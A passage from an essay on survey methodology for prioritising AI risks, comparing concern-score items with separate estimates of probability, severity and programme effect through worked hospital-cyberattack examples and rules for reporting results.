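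AI Impacts showed researchers a summary of the argument and asked how important the problem is, how hard it is compared with other problems in AI, and how valuable it is to work on today compared with those problems. These are the answers from 2023, when about 1,300 people responded to each question:

| | Higher | Middle | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 54% very important or among the most important in the field | 32% moderately important | 14% not important or not real |
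| Difficulty | 57% harder or much harder | 30% as hard | 13% easier or much easier |
| Value of working on it today | 31% more or much more valuable | 39% as valuable | 30% less or much less valuable |

Researchers thus tended to see the problem as important and hard, but not as more valuable to work on than others. These views are consistent, because the value of a year's work depends on two things:

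value of a year's work = good done by solving the whole problem × share of it that the year's work solves

Suppose solving Russell's problem would do four times as much good as solving a typical problem in AI, but a researcher makes only a quarter as much progress on it in a year. Then a year spent on either problem does the same amount of good.

Difficulty may not be the real explanation, however. The questions about difficulty and value compared Russell's problem with other problems in AI, but only one of the answers about importance did, and only 13% chose it ("among the most important problems in the field"). Somebody who thinks half the problems in AI are "very important" can say the same of this one and see no special reason to work on it.

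A hard problem can be a good one to work on. Curing every cancer is extremely hard, but research still produces better treatments. The value of more effort also depends on how many people already work on a problem, and the survey did not ask respondents how many they thought were working on this one.

The word "today" also makes the question partly about timing. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), two-thirds of researchers thought the problem at least moderately important, but only a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. By 2023 the figures had risen to 86% and 70%. Grace and colleagues report that researchers also came to see the problem as harder, which on its own should have made the work seem less valuable. Perhaps many researchers in 2016 thought it was too early to work on a danger from systems that did not exist yet.

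Respondents in 2023 also disagreed about the work's value, with almost as many answering "less valuable" as "more valuable". Researchers could use the published responses to test whether perceived difficulty explains this disagreement. If it does, then among people who rated the problem equally important, those who found it much harder than other problems should have rated the work less valuable.

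### More priority than now

AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. In 2023, 34% of respondents said "much more", 36% said "more", 22% said "about the same" and 8% said "less" or "much less". The share who wanted it prioritised more had been 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022.

This question is closer to a funder's than a concern item is, because it is about a change from the present. Someone who answers "more" presumably thinks that extra safety research would be worth more than whatever it replaced. But the answer depends on the gap between the current priority and the ideal one, and the survey didn't measure either.

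Suppose one researcher believes the world spends $50 million a year on AI safety research and wants it to spend $200 million. Another believes it spends $2 billion and thinks this is about right. The first answers "much more" and the second "about the same", although the second wants ten times as much spending as the first.

The baseline also makes the trend hard to interpret. Safety research surely grew between 2016 and 2023. If respondents had noticed this and wanted the same amount as before, fewer should have asked for more. They may have come to want much more of it, or they may have been thinking of its share of all AI research, which could have shrunk even as the amount grew.

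The definition of safety research was also broad, covering any AI-related research aimed mainly at minimising risks. The examples included work on extinction, making algorithms easier to understand and public policy. Half of the respondents in 2023 also saw an example about bias, which made no significant difference to the answers. A researcher who wants more work on unfair hiring software and one who wants more work on extinction could both have answered "more". The question also didn't specify what should get less priority in return. The 70% is good evidence that most of these researchers thought safety research was getting too little attention, but a funder can't use it to choose between projects.

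### Scoring 105 research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran a survey intended for exactly that choice. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, mostly authors of papers in those areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants rated only areas they knew about, on a scale from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", by responding to two statements:

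- **Importance:** resolving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million or so over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. The table shows some of the results.

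| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 |
| Securing the supply chain for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 |
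| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| Stopping models from copying themselves elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 |
| Limits of transformers, the design behind most language models | 2.33 | 3.67 | 8.56 |

Controlling access to models had the largest gap between the two ratings. It had one of the highest scores for importance, but its low tractability put it 44th out of the 76 areas with enough ratings. Research on the limits of transformers had the opposite pattern. Participants thought $10 million might well produce progress, but not much protection from severe harm.

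Respondents asked how concerned they were would probably have ranked access control near the top, and a small charity that followed that ranking might have spent its money badly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such security work needs larger and longer programmes, which governments are better placed to fund. The low tractability score applies only to a budget of $10 million over two years, so a government with $500 million could reasonably put access control first.

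The exact ranking is fragile. The area in first place had three ratings for importance, all of them 5, and four for tractability. One additional importance rating of 3 would have dropped it to joint fourth. The sixth-placed area, detecting hidden abilities, had 16 ratings on each scale and little disagreement, so its high score is more reliable. Another 29 areas, including everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, had too few ratings to rank, so their absence does not indicate how important they are.

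O'Brien and colleagues say they limited their list of the 15 most promising areas to those averaging at least 4 on both scales. But two of the 15 average below 4 on tractability (3.86 and 3.50), and two areas that meet both thresholds are missing. The list is instead the 15 areas with the highest products of the two scores, with a tie for last place. The area with 3.50, understanding how language models reason, also appears on their list of important areas that are hard to make progress in.

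Averages can also hide disagreement. Designing AI systems with verifiable safety received an average tractability rating of 3.33, but the 12 ratings varied so widely that some participants must have thought $10 million would help a great deal and others that it would achieve almost nothing. A funder would learn more from finding out why they disagreed than from the average.

Experts may also favour their own fields, and O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this because the survey was anonymous. Fifty-two of the 53 participants found at least one area both important and tractable, which O'Brien and colleagues treat as a strong signal. It is weaker than it looks, since participants chose which areas to rate and many presumably worked in them. Not every area scored highly, though. The ten people who rated the use of AI feedback to train AI systems gave it averages of only 3.1 for importance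 and 2.8 for tractability.

Agreement with the statements also shows only how sure people are that an effect would be "significant", not how large they expect it to be. One participant may be certain that a research area would cut the risk by 10%, and another may be certain of an 80% cut, yet both can "strongly agree". A third may see a one-in-four chance of removing the risk completely. That is an expected cut of 25%, but this participant might well disagree with the statement because the research would probably fail.

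The word "measurable" may also have favoured research that produces measurements. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. Even a good test for dangerous abilities prevents harm only if someone acts on the result.

The answers are now almost two years old, and the tractability ratings will probably go out of date first. Shortly after the survey closed, Coefficient Giving was inviting proposals for $40 million in grants across 21 areas, some of which the survey also covered. The next $10 million may achieve less in an area that has just received a large grant, or more if the grant trained people who now need funding. The MIT Delphi study is more recent but did not measure tractability.

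### Objections to scoring the factors separately

O'Brien and colleagues' scores resemble the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, whose three factors multiply to give the good done per extra dollar. O'Brien and colleagues don't score neglectedness separately, but their tractability statement specifies a sum of money, so it already covers much of what neglectedness would add.

An extra $10 million usually achieves more in a small field than in a large one, so anyone who considers what the money would achieve will tend to rate the smaller field as more tractable. Multiplying that rating by a neglectedness score would then count the field's small size twice.

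Such *double counting* is a common objection to the framework. Defenders reply that the framework defines tractability as the progress made from a proportional increase in effort, so the size of the field affects only neglectedness. This answers the objection in principle, but survey respondents may not keep to the definition. If they hear that only five people work on a problem, they may rate it as more neglected and also as more tractable, because they assume there are easy discoveries left.

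Multiplying the factors is valid even when they are related, though some critics also object to it for that reason. For example, a problem may be neglected because everyone who tried to solve it gave up. A room's area is its length times its width, even though long rooms are often wide as well. The relationship leads to mistakes only when someone estimates one factor from another, such as by assuming that a neglected problem must be tractable.

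A more serious objection is that respondents may use averages when they need the effect of the next dollar. Suppose a programme has spent $100 million and removed half of a problem. On average, each million removed 0.5% of the problem. But if the first $20 million removed 40% and the other $80 million only 10%, the recent rate is 0.125% per million, a quarter of the average. A respondent who calls the problem tractable because the programme has worked well may be thinking of early gains that further spending can't repeat.

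Returns can also rise as funding grows. If a vaccine trial costs $50 million and a charity has raised $40 million, the next $1 million may achieve nothing by itself, while the tenth would complete the trial. The charity needs to know whether others will provide the rest, which it can't learn from the average effect of a dollar or the effect of the next dollar alone. Neglectedness can count against a project like this, because a donor is more useful when others have already paid for most of it.

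Users of the framework usually respond by assuming that returns diminish steadily. If every doubling of spending solves the same share of a problem, the first dollars of a doubling do about 44% more good than its average dollar. An error of that size hardly matters when the estimates for two problems differ by a factor of ten. The assumption can be badly wrong for treaties, vaccine trials and other projects that succeed or fail as a whole, so for these it is better to estimate what a particular budget would achieve.

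Importance can also involve an average. Dividing the good done by the share of the problem solved assumes that every share is equally valuable. But fixing the backups at the ten largest hospitals might prevent half the deaths from cyberattacks while solving only a tenth of the technical problem. O'Brien and colleagues' importance statement has this weakness because it asks about completely resolving an area's core challenges, but $10 million will usually pay for only part of the work.

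Scales from 1 to 5 also compress large differences, as the MIT severity levels did. The average importance ratings in the survey ranged from 2 to 5, so no area could count as more than two and a half times as important as another, and a modest difference in tractability ratings could outweigh a huge difference in lives saved. The ranking also depends on the numbers assigned to the answers. If O'Brien and colleagues had scored the same answers from 0 to 4, access control would have dropped from 44th to 48th. Estimates in lives or dollars avoid this problem, though they are harder to give.

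A survey could skip the separate factors and ask how much harm an extra $10 million would prevent. Funders want this number, and asking for it directly avoids double counting. But to answer, each respondent needs to know how much harm the problem causes, how much the field already spends and how research in it progresses, and few people know all three. With separate questions, a virologist can estimate how much faster a larger laboratory would work, an economist can estimate the damage from a pandemic, and a funder can look up current spending.

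## A questionnaire that asks for each quantity separately

A survey with separate questions can borrow from a method that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed around 2000 for comparing very different risks. They wanted groups of people to work from the same facts and check their reasoning before settling on a ranking.

### Ranking risks after reading about them

Many rankings of risks followed the EPA's 1987 comparison. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) complained in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* that most rankings described risks in widely varying ways and used materials that made comparison difficult, and that nobody had checked whether the results were valid or repeatable.

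In the Carnegie Mellon method, specialists first choose the risks and write a standard summary of each. Every summary covers the same attributes, such as average deaths per year, the most deaths in a single event and how well scientists understand the danger. Participants then work through five steps:

1. They read the summaries and rank the risks on their own.
2. They say how much each attribute matters to them, and the organisers work out the ranking that these weights imply.
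3. They compare the two rankings and revise their own if they wish.
4. They discuss the risks and produce a group ranking.
5. They rank the risks privately once more, and may disagree with the group.

Suppose a participant gives deaths 80% of the weight and poor scientific understanding 20%. On scales from 0 to 100, bus crashes score 80 for deaths and 10 for poor understanding, while classroom mould scores 30 and 90. The weighted scores are 66 for crashes and 42 for mould. If she ranked mould above crashes, she may have overlooked something in the summaries, or she may care more about poor scientific understanding than she thought.

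Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tried the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked the dangers facing students at a fictional middle school. The direct and computed rankings were reasonably consistent. People who disagreed about which attributes mattered most still produced similar rankings, which can happen because a risk that is bad in several ways ranks near the top under most weights. Consistency and agreement were lower for a set of "high-variance" risks.

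In the autumn of 2012, 26 members of the American public used the method to rank ten dangers to the country, including hurricanes, pandemic flu and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They met in three groups for five or six hours each. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes another test, in which five groups of eight or nine people in China ranked environmental hazards. The table shows the average correlation between participants' rankings at the start and at the end.

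| Participants | First rankings | Final rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Risk managers | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| American public, group 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| American public, group 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| American public, group 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Chinese participants | 0.29 | 0.70 |

Agreement rose every time, although the increase in the second American group could be due to chance. This doesn't show that the final rankings were right, because everyone in a test had read the same summaries, and the Americans' final rankings were closer to their group's ranking than to their own first attempts. Still, the Americans' average ranking correlated at 0.83 with a ranking by expected deaths. Pandemic flu came first and cyberattacks last in both.

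The three American groups ranked a terrorist nuclear explosion first, third and sixth. Some participants thought it improbable because only a state had ever used nuclear weapons, while others thought terrorists would eventually get one. The rankings alone wouldn't have shown that participants disagreed partly about probability.

*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compares the deliberative method for ranking risks with a nationally representative survey and finds evidence that, as intended, the method makes people deliberate instead of relying on first impressions. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security has used an adapted version to compare cross-border threats. But participants in the standard method rank risks by concern and don't estimate what further spending would achieve.

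### Seven questions about one risk

The questionnaire below covers the risk from the hospital example. It begins with a definition and some assumptions:

> An "AI-enabled hospital attack" is a cyberattack that forces ten or more US hospitals to turn away emergency patients for at least 24 hours. The attackers must have used AI to find a weakness, write software or run the attack. Unless a question says otherwise, assume that laws and yearly spending on hospital cybersecurity stay as they are today, while AI and the attackers develop as you expect. You may answer "I don't know" to any question. Please give a short reason for each estimate.

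1. What is the chance that at least one AI-enabled hospital attack takes place between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031? Give the lowest plausible percentage, then the highest, then your best guess.
2. Suppose that at least one does. How many people would die by the end of 2031 because of all such attacks? Divide 100 points between 0–9, 10–99, 100–999, and 1,000 or more, according to how likely each range is. If you give the last range any points, what average number of deaths do you have in mind for it?
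3. How much did governments, hospitals and charities spend in 2026 on offline backups and recovery drills for US hospitals? Give the lowest plausible figure, the highest and your best guess. How sure are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true figure lies between your lowest and highest?
4. Suppose an extra $100 million, spent evenly over 2027 and 2028, pays for offline backups and recovery drills at the 500 hospitals least able to restore their systems. Nothing else changes. What is the chance of at least one AI-enabled hospital attack now? Give the lowest plausible percentage, the highest and your best guess.
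5. Suppose that at least one such attack takes place despite the programme. Please divide the 100 points again, and give a new average for the last range if you use it.
6. Who could start this programme within a year, using powers and money they already have? Tick all that apply: the federal government, state governments, hospitals, insurers, AI developers, charities, nobody.
7. Leaving your estimates aside, how worried do you personally feel about these attacks? Not at all, a little, fairly or very.

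Respondents give a second estimate of both the probability of a long shutdown and the number of deaths it would cause, because backups could reduce either or both. A survey that also covered financial losses would repeat the questions about deaths, asking for dollars lost instead.

The questionnaire asks about current spending to help explain why respondents disagree. The answers aren't used to calculate deaths averted, because estimates for a programme with a fixed cost should already take current spending into account.

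### Two people with the same concern score

The security manager and the intensive-care doctor from the hospital example both said they were "extremely" concerned. These could be their answers, with best guesses for the percentages and spending:

| | Security manager | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 80% | 10% |
| Points for 0–9, 10–99, 100–999, 1,000+ deaths | 50, 45, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 25, 75 |
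| Average for the last range | – | 2,500 |
| Spending in 2026 | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Chance with the programme | 20% | 10% |
| Points with the programme | 50, 45, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 30, 70 |
| Average for the last range with the programme | – | 2,500 |
| Who could start it | Federal government, hospitals | Federal government |
| Personal worry | Very | A little |

To calculate expected deaths, an analyst needs one number for each range. Using rough midpoints of 5, 50 and 500 for the first three, the average number of deaths if an attack happens is:

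- manager: (0.50 × 5) + (0.45 × 50) + (0.05 × 500) = 50
- doctor: (0.25 × 500) + (0.75 × 2,500) = 2,000

Multiplying by the chance of an attack gives 40 expected deaths for the manager and 200 for the doctor. With the programme, the doctor's average falls to 1,900. The results are:

| | Security manager | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths without the programme | 40 | 200 |
| Expected deaths with the programme | 10 | 190 |
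| Deaths averted | 30 | 10 |
| Deaths averted per $1 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cost per death averted | $3.3 million | $10 million |

The doctor expects five times as many deaths as the manager but thinks the programme would avert only a third as many. She is also less worried. These differences were not visible when both answered "extremely".

Their answers about spending suggest why they disagree about the programme, which adds $50 million a year. The manager thinks hospitals already spend $50 million, so the programme would double spending, and he or she expects it to cut expected deaths by 75%. The doctor thinks they spend $1 billion, so it would raise spending by 5%, and she expects it to cut expected deaths by 5%. Each 1% increase in spending therefore removes about 0.75% of the problem by the manager's estimates and 1% by the doctor's. The comparison is rough, since the first few per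 cent of an increase usually achieve more than the rest. Still, the doctor thinks the problem is much less neglected than the manager does, and she doesn't seem to think it is less tractable. Somebody can check how much hospitals spend, and if it is really only $50 million, she may decide that the programme would do far more than she thought.

Neither of them thinks a charity could start the programme, so a charity with $1 million can't assume it could avert 0.3 deaths, even if the manager is right. It would need a separate estimate for something it could do itself, such as training staff at one hospital.

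The manager's answers also reveal a fault in the definition. He expects backups to cut the chance of an attack from 80% to 20% because many hospitals would recover within 24 hours and those attacks would no longer count. But people could still die during a shorter shutdown. If these excluded attacks still kill ten people each on average, the estimate omits six expected deaths (60% of ten), and the programme averts 24 deaths instead of 30. A better version would include deaths from shorter shutdowns in both scenarios.

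The programme would also help after attacks that didn't involve AI. That benefit matters to a hospital regulator, so the survey should ask about it separately. Otherwise the regulator might reject a programme that is worth its cost only if its benefits after all cyberattacks are counted.

### Whether splitting a judgement makes it more accurate

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people to estimate ten factual quantities. Some estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated several components, which the researchers then combined. The table shows the typical error for six of the quantities. An error of 2 means the estimate was twice or half the true figure.

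| Question | Direct estimate | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting the question into parts improved the estimates for five of the six very large numbers but made them worse for three of the four smaller ones. For the number of Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so splitting the question didn't make it easier. Errors can also multiply. If someone overestimates two parts by 20% each, the product is 44% too high.

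This is encouraging for the hospital questionnaire, because few people have an intuitive sense of "expected deaths" and most would find a chance and a death toll easier to think about. But the experiment used facts from almanacs, and there is less evidence that splitting helps people estimate the probability of a future event.

Splitting a probability into many steps can produce a large error. Suppose an attack needs ten steps, and each has a 95% chance of success if the previous one worked. The whole attack then has about a 60% chance of success. An expert who estimates 90% for each step, which doesn't seem far off, gets 35%.

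Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split cyberattacks much further than the hospital questionnaire does. They calculate the expected yearly loss from each type of attack as follows:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of those attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is $50 million a year. Murray and colleagues then divide the chance of success into up to 14 steps.

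Their formula suits frequent attacks better than a question about the chance of at least one attack. Someone who expects several attacks a year would answer nearly 100%, and would still do so if attacks became ten times as common. For rare disasters, asking for a single probability is simpler and avoids multiplying many small mistakes.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas a quantity has no upper limit. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Mistakes like this are easy to find when each quantity has its own answer, but nobody would notice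 them in a concern score.

### Getting better estimates from experts

Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Experts research the questions and answer privately, discuss the results with a facilitator, and answer privately again. The organisers then combine the second set of answers. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that facilitators focus on the estimates where experts disagree most.

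*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) recommends asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess. This encourages people to consider evidence for extreme values before settling on a number. For quantities, experts also state how sure they are that their range contains the true value, and the organisers convert all the ranges to the same level of confidence.

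Suppose the security manager's best guess for current spending is $50 million, and he is 60% sure the true figure is between $30 million and $110 million. To get an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. This gives a range of about $23 million to $130 million, which he can change in the second round if it doesn't reflect what he believes.

The guide also gives an example in which discussion improved a group's estimate of the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts gave 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the average was 10.16. After discussion the average fell to 0.32, and the true figure was 0.14.

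That question was one of 14 in a test by Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked 76 people about future conditions on the reef, then waited for the measurements. Of the 44 people who changed any best guesses after discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges typically contained the true value for 69% of questions before the discussion and 77% after it. By then, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals.

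Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise had any important correlation with accuracy. If this is also true of AI, letting experts choose which risks they know enough to rate may improve a survey's accuracy less than its designers hope. This is only one study, though, and reef scientists get regular measurements that can correct their mistakes, unlike people forecasting unprecedented AI disasters.

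A survey on AI can at least include a few test questions whose answers will be known soon. For example, it could ask respondents for a range that they are 90% sure will contain the number of US hospitals that report a cyberattack in the next three months. Good answers wouldn't prove that someone can forecast a disaster in 2031, but someone whose 90% ranges are wrong half the time is probably overconfident about 2031 too.

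### Answer ranges, order and fatigue

People who divide points between categories tend to divide them too evenly. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports this in five studies. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but affected even top experts in decision analysis. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* mostly replicated related experiments, but found weaker effects.

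In the hospital questionnaire, someone with no idea how deadly an attack would be might put 25 points on each of the four ranges, which gives 1,000 deaths or more a 25% chance. If the survey split the last range at 10,000, the same person might put 20 points on each of the five ranges, raising that chance to 40%. Researchers can measure this effect by giving a randomly chosen half of the respondents different ranges. If the two halves disagree substantially about the chance of 1,000 deaths or more, researchers should report both figures.

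Earlier answers can also influence later ones. Prava, Clemen and colleagues treat each answer in an online survey as a mixture of the expert's belief, a pull towards an even split, and the influence of previous responses (*Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, 2016). In the hospital questionnaire, respondents who have just said 80% may adjust too little when they consider the programme, or they may lower the number because the word "programme" suggests that they should. To check for both problems, researchers could show some respondents only the scenario with the programme and compare their answers with everyone else's.

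The worry question comes last so that it doesn't make people anxious before they estimate anything. But estimating deaths may make them more worried. A survey mainly about public feeling should ask about worry first, and a large survey could randomise the question's position.

The most serious practical problem is length. Hemming and Burgman's guide recommends at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Asking seven questions about each of the 24 risks in the MIT study would make 168 questions, which would take more than eight days at that rate. Murray and colleagues asked each expert for 50 estimates, with reasons, for a single scenario, and only nine of the 43 people they approached agreed to take part.

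The solution is to ask each person about fewer risks. If the 272 MIT experts had each answered for three risks, every risk would have had 34 respondents on average. That would probably be enough, since the guide reports only minor improvements beyond six to 12 participants. Researchers would need to assign the risks partly at random, or the least popular ones would get too few answers.

### Objections to separate questions

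Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack by counting past ones, so readers may take "10%" to reflect more knowledge than anyone has. Murray and colleagues point out that a new kind of attack has no attackers and no attempts in the baseline. Multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero, so forecasters have to guess a starting figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

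Ranges help with this. Suppose the doctor thinks the chance of an attack could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 20%, and that the programme wouldn't change it. If her other answers stay the same, the programme averts between one and 20 deaths, and each death averted costs between $5 million and $100 million. A regulator willing to spend up to $10 million to avert a death couldn't tell from her answers whether to fund the programme. This is less satisfying than a single number but more useful than "extremely concerned", which hides the same uncertainty. For some risks the range will be so wide that the calculation doesn't help, and funders will have to rely on other arguments.

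Harms to rights and harms to life have no common unit, so a survey should report them in separate columns and leave the trade-off to whoever makes the decision. Suppose one programme averts 30 deaths, and another with the same cost averts 10 deaths and 2,000 wrongful arrests caused by faulty facial recognition. The second is better only if preventing 100 wrongful arrests is worth more than preventing one death. Forecasters have no special authority on that question, but voters and their representatives can debate it. The question doesn't arise when one programme does better in every column.

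General feelings can still influence every answer when the questions are separate, as the affect heuristic predicts. If dislike of AI leads someone to double both the probability and the death toll, their estimate of expected harm quadruples. Asking for reasons may help a little. A stronger safeguard is to ask security specialists only about the chance of an attack and emergency doctors only about the deaths, so that one person's feelings can't affect both numbers. The two groups must then have the same kind of attack in mind, so the definition matters even more. Feelings could still distort each group's answers, and no questionnaire can completely prevent this.

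Finally, concern can express values that expected deaths leave out, such as whether the victims accepted the risk or who profits from it. This is a good reason to ask about those values directly. For example, a survey could ask:

> One programme prevents ten deaths among hospital patients. Another, at the same cost, prevents deaths among people who chose a dangerous sport. How many deaths would the second have to prevent for you to consider the two equally good?

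Someone who answers 15 gives the patients' lives one and a half times as much weight. Another respondent may answer 10, or object to comparing lives at all, and the survey should allow for that. A policymaker can then see how consent affects the ranking, and can reject the weight without rejecting the forecast. Respondents will hold some values that no such question can capture, which they could express better in written comments or a discussion like the Carnegie Mellon groups'.

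### When one concern item is enough

A single question is enough when a survey only needs to measure worry. A hospital that wants to know whether patients need reassurance after an attack should ask how worried they are, and doesn't need their estimate of the death toll. A polling firm can also repeat the question every year to see whether worry is rising, as long as it doesn't conclude that the danger is rising too.

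A concern item can also help to shorten a long list before a more detailed survey, but it may remove risks that few people have heard of. So the organisers should add some low-scoring risks to the detailed survey, including any that specialists consider potentially very severe. When a decision involves dividing money between risks, a concern item can help choose which ones to investigate, but it shouldn't determine how much each one gets.

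### Rules for reporting the answers

Even a well-designed survey can mislead people if the report changes what the questions asked. These rules would prevent most of the mistakes:

- Print the exact question and answer options beside each result, and say who answered.
- Describe a concern score as concern. "70% chose 'extreme concern'" is accurate. "70% think this is the most likely danger" and "this is experts' top priority" are not.
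- Give the share of respondents who chose each answer on an ordinal scale, instead of averaging the levels.
- State the event, the period and the assumed policies whenever you report a probability.
- Show the spread of individual answers as well as the median and mean, so that readers can tell broad agreement from a few extreme estimates.
- Keep deaths, money and violations of rights separate. If you combine them, publish the weights.
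- If the same people estimated probability and severity, multiply each person's answers before averaging. The manager and the doctor give an average probability of 45% and an average toll of 1,025 deaths, which multiply to 461. But their own expected deaths are 40 and 200, an average of 120. The higher figure combines the manager's high probability with the doctor's high death toll, and neither of them believes in both.
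- Call something a priority only if you can name the action, its cost, who could take it and what it would achieve compared with other uses of the money.

A report on the two hospital respondents could then say: "Both were extremely concerned. One expected 40 deaths by the end of 2031 and thought a $100 million backup programme would prevent 30 of them. The other expected 200 and thought the programme would prevent ten." A headline writer would have to shorten this, but could still avoid calling hospital attacks the "top priority", since neither respondent compared them with any other risk.
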